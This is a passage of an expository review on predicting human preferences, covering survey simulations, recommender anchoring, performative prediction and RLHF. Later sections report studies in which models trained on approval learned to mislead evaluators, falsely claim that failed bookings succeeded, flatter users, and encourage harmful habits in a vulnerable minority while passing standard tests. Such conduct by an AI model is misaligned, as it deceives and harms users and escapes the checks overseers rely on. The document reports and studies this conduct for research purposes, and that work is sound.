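*When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (Jia, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder test, in which simulations of people in a Dutch household panel were built from answers given before 2023 and had to predict later ones. In one of the paper's two tasks, the language model GPT-5.4 matched 48% of answers with no information about the person, 51% with background facts and 53% with a profile and the most relevant earlier answers. The simulations did worst on questions that divided people and on respondents with rare patterns of answers. A personal predictor would be most useful in these cases, because the most common answer is a poor guide.

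The Dutch simulations improved more at matching the population as a whole. The distance between the predicted and actual spread of answers fell from 0.53 to 0.31, where 0 is a perfect match. But when the researchers grouped people by their real answers and again by their predicted answers, the two groupings mostly matched no better than chance.

Kinzinger and Hartmann report higher accuracy, up to 78.8% on 183 questions, for 500 members of a German panel, but their measure gives partial credit. Predicting 6 when the person answered 5 on a seven-point scale scores 0.83, whereas Park and colleagues would count it as wrong. The best correlation across people was 0.59, which suggests the simulations picked up real differences between individuals. More information about the person helped, but each addition helped less.

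A data source can also describe a population accurately without accurately predicting individuals' answers. In the American study, the public 2022 GSS matched the overall spread of participants' answers better than any of the main simulations, although it contained no information about the participants themselves. An old survey may therefore be better than simulations for estimating what share of a population holds a view.

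Even in the combined simulation, people's opinions followed their political ideology too closely. The average correlation between attitudes and ideology was 0.26 among the participants themselves, 0.38 in the combined simulation and 0.57 in the demographic one. A simulation with this fault will tend to miss issues on which a liberal holds a conservative view.

### When people contradict themselves

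All of these scores measure accuracy against one recorded answer, although people often answer differently the next time. In the kidney study by Boerstler and colleagues, participants departed from their usual choice on controversial pairs 10 to 18% of the time, so a predictor that always gave each person's usual choice would still get that share of answers wrong.

In the GSS retest, participants repeated 79% of their answers on the 30 social and moral questions, about the same as on political ones. They may have seemed more consistent than they were, because they could have remembered their answers from two weeks earlier. Park and colleagues compared their retest with estimates by Hout and Hastings, who used GSS panels interviewed three times at two-year intervals. On questions about gender and family, the correlation between Park and colleagues' two rounds was 0.75, while Hout and Hastings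 estimated the reliability of a single answer at 0.57. On sex and abortion, the figures were 0.90 and 0.82.

Three interviews can separate random wavering from real changes of mind. Let $\rho$ be the reliability of a single answer and $s$ the stability of the underlying view from one interview to the next. In the simplest case, answers from neighbouring interviews have a correlation of $\rho s$, and answers from the first and third have a correlation of $\rho s^2$. Reliability is then $(\rho s)^2 / (\rho s^2) = \rho$. If the correlations are 0.63 and 0.567, for example, reliability is 0.70 and stability is 0.90. Two interviews give only the product, 0.63, which isn't enough to tell whether answers differ because they are unreliable or because views have changed.

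The right target for a predictor depends on why a person's answers differ. Suppose someone chooses patient A in six sessions out of ten and patient B in four. If the choices alternate irregularly, the person seems torn, and the best description is a 60% chance of choosing A. Always predicting A would be right more often than always predicting B, but it would hide the person's doubt. If the four choices of B all came in the last four sessions, the person has probably changed their mind, and B is the better prediction. If the person chose B by mistake, those choices should be ignored. A predictor could also target the answer the person would give after careful thought, but none of these records contains that answer.

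A reasonable default is therefore to predict how often the person would give each answer, giving recent answers more weight when there are signs of a lasting change. Developers should report these probabilities instead of reducing them to a single answer.

The simulations' single answers do not show this uncertainty. When the researchers ran the interview simulation twice, it gave the same GSS answer 96% of the time, compared with 80% for the people themselves. But the model gave useful probabilities when prompted for them. Park and colleagues collected these for 200 participants and scored them by the squared difference between the probabilities and the actual answer. As a baseline, they used the sample's overall percentages as the forecast for every participant. Error was 3% lower than the baseline for the demographic simulation, 21% lower for the interview simulation and 28% lower for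 the combined simulation. The probabilities were also well calibrated, meaning that answers given a 70% chance were correct about 70% of the time.

Measured accuracy also depends on when the person gave the answers being predicted. The main results compare predictions with answers from the first round, when participants also gave the survey answers used to build some of the simulations. Against answers from two weeks later, accuracy fell by 2.1 points for the combined simulation, 1.6 for the survey simulation, 0.9 for the interview simulation and 0.1 for the demographic simulation. One plausible explanation is that survey answers from the same sitting share a passing mood or a habit of using the scale. A predictor meant for future use should be tested on answers from a later date, as in the Dutch study.

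### Answers given without sight of the prediction

In all of these tests, people answered without seeing the model's predictions. The tests therefore measure prediction fairly, but a score of 72.8% does not show how often the same simulation would be right about people who had read its output.

Showing people the prediction could raise or lower the simulation's measured accuracy. Someone who is torn might accept the prediction, as many annotators did when they saw GPT-4's suggested labels, making the simulation look more accurate, while someone who dislikes being predictable might choose the opposite. The effect might be largest on the difficult moral questions where people's answers are least stable.

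Another limitation of the American study is that every participant completed the interview before the first survey. Two hours of talk about race, policing and money may have changed some of their survey answers, and GPT-4o chose many of the interview questions. It was not rewarded for making people easier to predict, so there was no incentive to influence them. But without a group that skipped the interview, the researchers could not measure whether the interview changed the answers.

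To measure how seeing a prediction affects people's answers, researchers could show a random half of the participants their simulation's answers before the second round of questions. If, for example, the predictions matched 71% of the second-round answers from participants who hadn't seen them and 80% from those who had, the nine-point difference would be an estimate of the simulation's influence, and only the 71% would measure its accuracy.

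## Recommenders that show people predictions of their own taste

Recommender researchers have run experiments of this kind since 2003. Many film sites and shops display a predicted rating next to an item, such as "4.5 stars for you", and later ask the customer for their own rating. The company uses that rating to train its next model and to measure how accurate the last one was. If the displayed number changes the customer's answer, it distorts both the training data and the accuracy measurement.

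### How far a displayed rating moves the answer

Cosley, Lam and colleagues ran experiments for *Is seeing believing?* (2003) with members of MovieLens, a film recommendation site that their research group at the University of Minnesota had created. In one, members re-rated films. Those who saw no prediction were fairly consistent with their old ratings. When the site displayed a "prediction" one point above or below a member's old rating, the new rating tended to move in the same direction. According to Innovations Report's *Good ratings gone bad*, some members switched from a negative rating to a positive one, or the reverse. Members rating films for the first time also moved towards the displayed number, whether or not the researchers had altered it. But they were less satisfied with a system that gave inaccurate predictions.

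Some of these members may have forgotten how much they liked a film. To rule this out, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2011), in *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects*, had people watch or read something new in a laboratory and rate it straight away. In the first of three experiments, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known sitcom. Most also saw a message that a recommender system expected them to rate it 1.5 or 4.5 out of 5, but the researchers had assigned these numbers at random.

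| When participants saw the number | Average rating after seeing 1.5 | Average rating after seeing 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the episode | 2.78 | 3.48 |
| After the episode | 2.88 | 3.43 |
| Before the episode, from a system described as being in early development | 2.83 | 3.08 |

People who saw no number gave an average rating of 3.22. Showing the number before the episode had about the same effect as showing it afterwards, which suggests that it changed how people turned their experience into a rating, not the experience itself. The effect was much smaller, and no longer statistically significant, when the message described the system as unfinished. The journal version, *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013), concludes that the effect depended on how reliable people thought the system was, so they were not just drifting towards any number they saw.

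The other two experiments used a real recommender. In the first, it predicted how each of 197 people would rate a television show they had not seen. The researchers then showed each person the true prediction, a number 1.5 points higher, a number 1.5 points lower, or no prediction. Relative to the true predictions, ratings were 0.52 points higher in the group that saw raised numbers than in the group that saw lowered ones. In the last experiment, 61 people rated jokes, and the researchers altered the predictions by various amounts up to 1.5 points. On average, ratings moved by 0.35 points for each point of alteration, but the effect varied a lot between people, and for some it was absent or slightly reversed.

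These experiments also included true predictions, which are what a real site normally shows. The published averages and spreads imply that, for jokes, the typical (root-mean-square) error was 0.99 points when people saw the true prediction and 1.07 when they saw none. For television shows, it was 0.97 and 0.95, so showing the prediction did not reduce the error. These effects are much weaker than the 35% reduction in apparent error that would occur if people simply moved 35% of the way from their own opinion to the displayed number. The evidence that altered numbers move ratings is therefore stronger than the evidence that showing true predictions makes a recommender look more accurate.

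One possible reason is that the pull weakens when a prediction is far from the person's own reaction. *Assimilation and Contrast* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2022) found in a laboratory experiment that a displayed rating can also push people's ratings away from it, depending on how far it is from their own reaction. If a prediction leads someone to expect a masterpiece and they find the film average, they may rate it lower than they would have without the prediction.

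The way a site presents its predictions also affects how much they bias people's own ratings. *Effects of Personalized and Aggregate Top-N Recommendation Lists on User Preference Ratings* (2021) reports three laboratory experiments in which a list of recommended items, without predicted ratings, had no discernible effect on the ratings people gave afterwards. Emory Business' *Online ratings systems shouldn’t just be a numbers game* describes studies in which graphic displays biased people less than numbers did. The bias was stronger when people entered their rating on the same kind of display that had shown them the prediction.

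Anchoring, the tendency to give answers close to a number one has just seen, is well established for factual estimates but less so for preferences. Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019) note in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* that earlier studies of preferences had produced inconsistent results. The recommender experiments have produced more consistent results, but a few overlapping teams did much of this work.

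Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2022), in *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution*, call the effect of a recommendation on later ratings "preference pollution". They point out that a recommender also distorts its data by influencing which items people try and therefore rate. A listener who has never clicked on a jazz album may dislike jazz, or the service may never have shown them any. Hiding the predicted ratings could fix the pollution but would not fix this second distortion.

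### Retraining on answers the model has changed

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) works out the mathematics of what happens when a company keeps retraining on such answers. The paper defines a prediction as performative if it changes the outcome it is meant to predict.

Let $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ be the distribution of data that people produce while model $\theta$ is in use, and let $\ell(z;\theta)$ be the model's loss on one piece of data $z$. If $\theta_t$ is the current model, retraining chooses the next one as follows:

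$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_t)}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big]$$

In words, the new model is the one that best fits the answers people gave while they were seeing the old model's predictions. A model is *stable* if retraining on the answers it produced gives the same model again. A model is *optimal* if it has the lowest loss once its own effect on the answers is included:

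$$\theta_{\text{opt}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big]$$

The formulas differ only in which model produces the data. Retraining uses data from the old model, whereas the formula for the optimal model scores each candidate on the data that candidate would produce. This creates an incentive to influence people, because a candidate can score better by making them easier to predict.

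Suppose a user approves of a certain kind of film 40% of the time when they see no prediction, and with probability $0.3 + 0.5p$ when they see a predicted chance of approval $p$. A model trained on answers given without predictions predicts 0.4. Showing this prediction raises approval to 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5. The company retrains on the new answers and displays 0.5, which raises approval to 0.55, and the next round raises it to 0.575. Each round halves the remaining distance to 0.6, where the prediction equals the approval rate and retraining no longer changes it.

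The user would approve 40% of the time without the display, but approves 60% of the time when shown the final model's prediction of 60%. An audit of the model would find no error, because the prediction matches the user's behavior. The model has raised the user's approval rate by 20 percentage points, even though nothing in its training rewarded it for doing so.

The drift in this example depends on the assumption that seeing any prediction adds 10 percentage points to the user's approval rate, perhaps because a recommendation makes the film seem more worthwhile. With anchoring alone, the user would move halfway from their own 40% towards the displayed number. Their approval rate would be $0.2 + 0.5p$, and retraining would leave the prediction at 40%. The laboratory experiments show no such boost. Average ratings for television shows were almost the same with a true prediction as with none,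 and ratings for jokes were slightly lower with one.

Anchoring slows the correction of mistakes. If a fault makes every joke's predicted rating one point too high, the experiments suggest that the next ratings will be about 0.35 points too high. A model retrained only on those ratings will have the same 0.35-point error, and the errors in the next two rounds will be about 0.12 and 0.04. If the displayed predictions didn't affect ratings, one round of retraining would remove the whole error. Innovations Report similarly concludes from Cosley and colleagues' results that recommenders will take longer to recover from fake ratings than people had expected.

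Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if the data respond weakly enough to the model and the loss function is smooth and strongly convex. For a model that predicts a single approval rate and is scored by squared error, approval must rise by less than one point for every point added to the prediction. In the film example it rises by half a point, which meets this condition. They also show that, under similar conditions, the stable and optimal models are close when the data respond only a little.

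The two models can still be noticeably different. Suppose the company scores the film model by log loss on each individual answer. At the stable point, where the model displays 60% and the user approves 60% of the time, the average loss is 0.67. If the model instead displayed 82%, the user would approve about 71% of the time and the loss would fall to 0.64, its minimum. Log loss is normally lowest when the model reports the true probability, but here an exaggerated prediction scores better because displaying it makes the user's answers more one-sided, which lowers the loss by more than the error in the predicted rate raises it.

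Ordinary retraining would never find the 82% prediction, but a company that kept whichever version had the lowest loss in live use could.

There can also be more than one stable point. For example, a person might approve of a proposal half the time when they hear no prediction. If a system tells them they will approve, they approve 90% of the time, and if it tells them they will reject the proposal, they reject it 80% of the time. Both predictions are self-fulfilling. Whichever one the system announces first, most of the new answers will match it, and retraining on those answers will confirm it.

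A learner scored on whether its prediction matches the person's answer after they see it will announce approval if it has tried both announcements, because approval gives 90% accuracy and disapproval gives 80%. Without an announcement, no predictor could be right about this person more than half the time. The extra 40 points come from the announcement's effect on the person, not from knowledge of what they thought beforehand. The learner would choose approval only because this person goes along with it more readily, whether or not the proposal is good for them.

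### Learning to change the audience

Whether a real learner would discover such a strategy depends on how developers train it. Krueger and colleagues' forecasting test showed that an outer loop of selection can reveal a hidden incentive. They also built a simple simulation of a content recommender, in which recommendations affect which users come back and what interests them. Systems trained with a strong outer loop became more accurate partly by changing their users.

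They propose a remedy called context swapping, which moves the competing learners between groups of users during training. A learner that makes its users easier to predict then loses those users to another learner, so it gains little or no advantage when the outer loop picks the best scorers. This worked in the researchers' simple tests. A platform could do something similar by regularly reassigning users between the versions it is comparing, but this would also make it harder to measure a version's legitimate long-term benefits, such as helping people discover music they come to love.

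A system can also learn to change users without an outer loop if its training rewards long-term results. Carroll and colleagues note that a recommender cannot make someone addicted in a single step but might do so over many. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions lead to the most reward, can credit an early recommendation for clicks that come much later. A system trained only to get the next click isn't rewarded for changing the user in ways that lead to later clicks, though its recommendations may still change the user by accident.

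*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) tested this with simulated users whose preferences changed in response to what they saw. Recommenders trained for long-term engagement learned to shift those preferences towards content that made the users easier to satisfy. The paper then trained a model of how users' preferences change on records of past interactions, and used it to estimate a new recommender's effect before anyone used the recommender.

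They also proposed penalising unwanted shifts. In outline, the recommender maximises

$$\sum_{t}\Big[\,e_t - \lambda\, d\big(u_t,\, u_t^{\text{safe}}\big)\Big]$$

where $e_t$ is the user's engagement at time $t$, $u_t$ is their estimated preferences and $u_t^{\text{safe}}$ is the preferences they would have after changes that the designers consider acceptable. The function $d$ measures the distance between the two, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily the distance counts. If $\lambda$ is 0, the recommender pursues engagement alone. In the simulations, recommenders trained with a penalty avoided manipulative shifts and still kept users engaged.

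The hardest part is deciding which changes in preferences are safe. One option is to treat only the user's starting preferences as safe, but this penalizes the system for every change, including when a reader of political news becomes better informed. The 2022 paper suggests using the preferences the person would have developed without the recommender's interference. This allows for ordinary changes of mind, but nobody can observe those preferences directly, and they are hard even to define for someone who has used recommenders since childhood. Another approach rewards the recommender for clicks that the user would have made with their starting preferences.

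The penalty also depends on the model of how people change. If that model has learned only from recommenders already in use, it may miss the effects of a very different one, and a system trained against it could exploit its mistakes. The experiment is also limited by its use of simulated users, because the researchers chose how their preferences respond to content. It shows that long-term training can exploit changeable preferences, but finding out how changeable real preferences are requires studying real users.

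### Do real recommenders make people more predictable?

The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the 2022 paper, had argued more boldly in his book *Human Compatible* (2019) that an algorithm designed to maximise clicks does best by changing users so that their clicks become more predictable, because it can then show them things they are very likely to click on. He suggested that people with extreme political views may be especially predictable, in which case the algorithm would get more clicks by pushing users towards extremes.

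This is true of a real platform only if its recommendations change what people want, the change makes people easier to predict, and the system has learned to cause the change because it raises the score. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

High engagement, in particular, does not establish any of them. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) simulates a recommender that chooses one video a day for a user whose preferences never change. Each video has five features that may match the user's preferences and five, such as cliffhangers, that may exploit the user's weaknesses. The chance that the user watches to the end is $e^{-\Delta_R^2-\Delta_p^2}$, where $\Delta_R$ is the video's mismatch with the user's preferences and $\Delta_p$ is its mismatch with their weaknesses.

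A recommender given both sets of features and optimized for completed views got users to finish about 77% of its videos, compared with 46% for one that always chose the video the user would most enjoy. The first left users worse off than if they had done something else and the second left them better off, though this result depends on the value the researchers assigned to the alternatives. A system that started with only the user's preferences served them less well as it learned their weaknesses. So a platform can hold people's attention against their interests by learning about them, without changing them.

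There is good evidence that recommenders influence behaviour. *The Economics of Recommender Systems* describes a field experiment on MovieLens in which researchers randomly varied the films the site recommended to each member and asked members what they expected to think of films they hadn't seen. According to the summary in *You Know What You Will Like* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026), the recommendations changed members' expectations, which in turn changed what they watched. But this doesn't necessarily mean their tastes changed, because a recommendation may only tell someone that a film is the kind of comedy they already like.

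An experiment on Spotify comes closer to measuring predictability. Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020), in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, found that personalised podcast recommendations increased podcast listening by about 29% but reduced the diversity of what each listener played by about 12%. Someone who plays fewer kinds of podcast is probably easier to predict. This supports part of Russell's claim, although the listeners may have narrowed their choices only because the app showed them certain podcasts.

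Experiments on political opinion give a mixed picture:

- **Facebook and Instagram.** Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, switched some users to a feed in order of time for three months around the 2020 US election. They spent much less time on the platforms, but their political polarisation did not change significantly.
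- **A copy of YouTube.** Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, built a video site resembling YouTube and altered its recommendations for nearly 9,000 people. The effects on opinions were small at most.
- **X, formerly Twitter.** Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Users who moved from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became more conservative on several issues. Users who moved the other way showed no comparable change. Neither switch had a significant effect on hostility between parties.

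The X result weakens the reassuring reading of the Facebook and Instagram result. Gauthier and colleagues found that X's algorithm led users to follow conservative activists, and that users kept following them after it was switched off. If something similar happens on other platforms, turning an algorithm off for three months will not reveal how it affected people over the previous years. But the X experiment doesn't support Russell's explanation either, because the algorithm promoted conservative content, and moving people in one political direction is different from making them easier to predict.

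None of these political experiments measured predictability itself. A platform could measure it by randomly giving some new users personalised recommendations and others an unpersonalised selection. After several months, it could offer both groups the same new items and compare how well equally good models, each trained on the same amount of data per user, predict their choices. The items must be the same because people choosing from a narrow range seem predictable whatever their taste. Even a clear difference between the groups would not show whether the system had learned to cause it or had done so by accident.

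Chen and colleagues provide indirect evidence from MovieLens. Between March 2023 and May 2024, the site asked members how they expected to rate films they said they had not seen. Members ignored 98.8% of about 3 million prompts but gave 26,020 forecasts. In 551 cases, the member rated the film at least a day later, which allowed the researchers to compare the member's forecast with those of several recommenders:

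| Forecast | Correlation with the later rating | Pairs of a member's films put in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| The member's own | 0.69 | 72% |
| MovieLens's recommender | 0.34 | 56% |
| Recommenders the researchers trained | 0.54 to 0.59 | 64% to 67% |

The members clearly did better than the site's own recommender. They also clearly beat the newly trained recommenders at predicting the ratings themselves, but the difference in predicting the order of a member's films was small enough to be due to chance. Adding the member's forecast to a model that combined all the machine forecasts reduced its average squared error by 26%, so members evidently knew something about their own taste that their past ratings did not reveal.

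A member's forecast might have influenced their later rating, just as a displayed prediction can. The researchers checked this with films that members had rated years earlier and then reported as unseen. These ratings came before the forecasts, so the forecasts could not have influenced them, yet the correlation was still 0.67. Selection may also have skewed the results, since members rated only about 2% of the films they had made forecasts for, and people tend to watch what they expect to like. The members' advantage remained when the researchers gave more weight to the kinds of films underrepresented among those rated.

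The site's recommender reached a correlation of only 0.34, lower than would be expected if years of recommendations had made these members' tastes highly predictable. The trained recommenders matched or beat the members on old films with many ratings, but Chen and colleagues attribute this to the amount of data available, not to any change in the members. MovieLens is also an unlikely place to find the effect Russell described, because it is a university research site that does not depend on keeping people clicking.

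## Chatbots trained to raise a predicted approval score

A chatbot writes a new reply each time, whereas a film site can only recommend films that already exist. Developers can therefore train a chatbot towards whatever wording a preference predictor scores highest. AI companies commonly do this with a reward model, which predicts which replies people will approve of. The training rewards anything that wins approval, including flattery and confident mistakes.

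### From pairwise choices to a score

Developers show people a prompt $x$ and two replies, A and B, and ask which is better. They then fit a reward model that gives every reply a score $r$, so that the probability of preferring A depends on the difference between the two scores:

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A)\,-\,r(x,B))}}$$

This is the logistic function of the score difference, and the two-option case of the formula Jeon and colleagues used (with $\beta$ set to 1). If A scores 2.0 and B scores 0.5, the difference is 1.5 and the model predicts that people will prefer A 82% of the time. The log loss is 0.20 if the person chose A and 1.70 if they chose B. Adding 100 to both scores would change nothing, so a score has meaning only relative to the scores of other replies to the same prompt.

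The developers then train the chatbot by reinforcement learning. It writes replies, the reward model scores them, and the training makes high-scoring replies more likely. In outline, the chatbot $\pi$ maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \lambda\, D(\pi, \pi_0)$$

where $y$ is its reply, $\pi_0$ is the chatbot before this stage and $D$ measures how far its replies have drifted from those of $\pi_0$. The penalty, weighted by $\lambda$, keeps the chatbot near the kind of text on which the reward model learned to predict people's choices. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

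### Why raising a score differs from predicting it

Random errors in a reward model mostly cancel out when developers use it to estimate average approval, but not when they use it to choose the highest-scoring reply. Suppose each score is the reply's real quality plus a random error that averages zero, and both are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. If a chatbot writes 100 replies and keeps the one with the highest score, that reply will score about 3.5 points above average, but its quality will be only about 1.8 points above average. The rest is error, because choosing the highest score favors replies with large positive errors.

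More data would shrink these errors, but even a perfect predictor of approval can be a bad training target. Suppose people favor replies that agree with them by the equivalent of 0.5 points. An accurate reward model will then correctly predict that, 62% of the time, they will choose a reply that agrees with them over an equally good one that doesn't. A chatbot trained to raise that model's score gains half a point for agreeing with the user, even when the user is wrong.

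The chatbot can learn what swayed the raters even from a fixed log of ratings. If the developers keep collecting ratings of its replies, the chatbot also has an incentive to influence the raters, because when it talks someone into approving of a reply, that reply enters the log as a good one.

### Do wrong answers become more convincing?

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using factual tasks so that they could check whether people's judgements were correct. In one task, a language model answered a question about a long passage by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. In the other, it wrote a computer program. The researchers recruited 35 experienced readers to judge the answers and 10 students with programming experience to judge the programs. The readers had the passage in front of them and three minutes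 per answer. The students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Both groups were paid more for correct judgements.

For the reading task, the researchers trained one version with a reward model built from judgements of similar arguments, and another with a reward model built from comparisons of two chatbots' replies by visitors to the website Chatbot Arena. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests, because the students mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

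| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval of all answers | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely changed. The evaluators put in at least as much effort after the training as before, so carelessness does not explain their mistakes. The trained model's invented evidence was more convincing, and its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the students wrote. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, the model became more accurate and its remaining mistakes misled people far less often.

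A later replication casts doubt on how much of this would happen in ordinary training. ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* reports that the training code cut the passages so short that 86 to 88% of the questions became unanswerable, and that the reward models did not see the passages. The language model therefore could not learn to answer most questions correctly, and the reward models could not have detected correct answers.

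The replicators reran the Chatbot Arena version with the full passages, a newer language model and an instruction to give reasons before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the passages again but kept their other changes, the model barely learned to do better than guessing. Wen and colleagues responded that limited information is realistic because human raters often lack the time to check a long text. Raters do often face that limit, but a developer would normally give the chatbot itself the full passage.

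The replication did not repeat the human study, so it does not show whether the remaining wrong answers would still have fooled people. It also covered only one of the three versions, although the code for the programming task had a milder form of the same fault. Together, the two studies suggest that RLHF favours persuasion over accuracy mainly when neither the chatbot nor the reward model can distinguish true answers from false ones. This may often be the case for value questions, such as whether someone should forgive their brother, because no passage settles the answer.

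### Aiming at the users who can be swayed

Unlike most paid raters, users tell a chatbot about themselves, and companies can collect their reactions for free through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) simulated what could happen if a company trained a chatbot on those reactions.

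They used one language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, as the chatbot and had another model play the user and rate each conversation from 1 to 10. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations counted as a thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as a thumbs-down. The researchers trained the chatbot on these, generated new conversations and repeated the process until the ratings stopped rising. The chatbot began as a model with safety training that mostly behaved well, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four settings:

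- **Therapy.** Users wanted support for a harmful habit, and the chatbot learned to encourage gambling, drug use and theft.
- **Booking.** The booking tool always failed, and the chatbot learned to claim that it had worked or to talk users out of the trip.
- **Advice.** Users were unsure whether to try something risky, and the chatbot learned to leave out the dangers. The researchers had set up this case so that users who took the risk enjoyed it and gave better ratings afterwards.
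- **Politics.** The chatbot learned to agree strongly with whatever view the user's question implied.

Only the advice setting clearly involves changing people to get better ratings later. In the therapy setting, the chatbot exploited a wish the user already had, much as Gorman and Armstrong's simulated recommender exploited fixed weaknesses. Williams and colleagues call this "feedback gaming" and reserve "tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes to a person.

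In another version of the therapy setting, only some users rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when they made up just 2% of users, the chatbot learned to encourage them and to behave properly with everyone else. Treating the two groups differently can produce a higher average rating than treating everyone the same. Suppose most users rate an honest reply 7 and an encouraging one 2, while the vulnerable 2% rate them 3 and 9. The average rating is 6.92 if the chatbot is honest with everyone, 2.14 if it encourages everyone, and 7.04 if it encourages only the vulnerable users. Switching from honesty with everyone to this targeted approach raises the average by only 0.12, which a company tracking it would barely notice, but raises each vulnerable user's rating by 6 points. In a forum post with the same title as the paper, the researchers suggest that the number of such examples matters more than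 their share, which would put a service with many users at greater risk of this behavior.

Standard tests did not reveal the problem. After training in which 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot scored no worse than before on public tests of flattery and toxic language, because nothing in those tests marked the user as vulnerable. The chatbot's written reasoning was not a reliable warning either, since it usually justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

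Critics on the forum LessWrong pointed out that the chatbot in the experiment received notes on each user, and that these notes described vulnerable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Carroll, who posts there as micahcarroll, agreed that this was a poor design choice. He also withdrew the word "scheming" because other researchers use it for something more specific. He admitted that a caption had wrongly described the rise in one flattery score as small for even the most harmful models.

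He argued that the notes had probably made the harmful behaviour harder to learn, since safety training makes a chatbot more careful with gullible people. Follow-up tests partly support this. When the only clue to whether a user was vulnerable was their favourite colour, the chatbot learned to use it. When it had no clues at the start and had to identify vulnerable users during the conversation, 75% of its conversations with them were harmful, compared with 20% of those with other users. But half of the users in these tests were vulnerable, so the tests do not show that the chatbot would find a 2% minority without the notes.

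All the users were also simulated, and the researchers chose settings where they expected trouble. The study shows that a chatbot can learn through ordinary training to find and exploit a vulnerable minority if its members reliably reward harmful replies, but it doesn't show how many real people do so.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. AI researchers call such excessive agreement or flattery sycophancy.

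ChatGPT's training combines several reward signals for things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the reply. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and added newer data. Each change had looked helpful when tested alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that the user ratings probably made the problem worse.

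The checks before release mostly failed to catch the flattery. The model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of them measured flattery. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. However, people seemed to like the new version in a trial with a small share of users, so OpenAI released it. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision. User approval therefore influenced both the training and the decision to release the model. The trial served the same function as the outer loop in Krueger and colleagues' forecasting test.

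This is good evidence that approval can mislead a company about its own product. It's weaker evidence about the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not report results for the same model trained without that data.

### What flattery does to people's judgement

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether flattery changes how people judge themselves. If it only made conversations more pleasant, rewarding it would do little harm.

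Researchers first gave 11 chatbots 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The community had blamed the writer in every post, but the chatbots sided with the writer 51% of the time on average. Guessing would give about the same figure, so this result alone does not show whether the chatbots were flattering the writers or judging poorly. On general requests for advice, the chatbots also endorsed people's past or planned actions much more often than human advisers did. The researchers tested these models in 2025, and companies have since replaced many of them.

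In the most realistic of three experiments, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who talked to a flattering version rated themselves about 25% more in the right than those who talked to a critical version, and were about 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, in which people imagined themselves in someone else's dispute. Neither a warmer tone nor telling people that a human had written the reply significantly changed these judgements.

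People also preferred the flattering version. The 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues reports that, in the live conversations, they rated its replies 9% higher in quality and said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. People described the flattering and critical versions as fair or objective about equally often.

These comparisons do not include a neutral chatbot. The researchers instructed one version to treat the person's behaviour as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to treat it as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. The difference in results between them could come from the flattery, the condemnation or both. People would unsurprisingly rather return to a chatbot that hasn't condemned them.

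In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people ten tasks each from a set of 30, such as investing money, sharing it with a stranger or judging a public policy. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Before deciding, they chatted with an ordinary AI model or one instructed to be more flattering, except for a group that decided without AI.

The ordinary model was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's leaning. Despite this bias, it brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. Most of the 249 experts the researchers surveyed had expected it to push them apart. With the more flattering model, the bias rose to 59 points and the two sides converged less, but they ended up no further apart than people who had not used AI.

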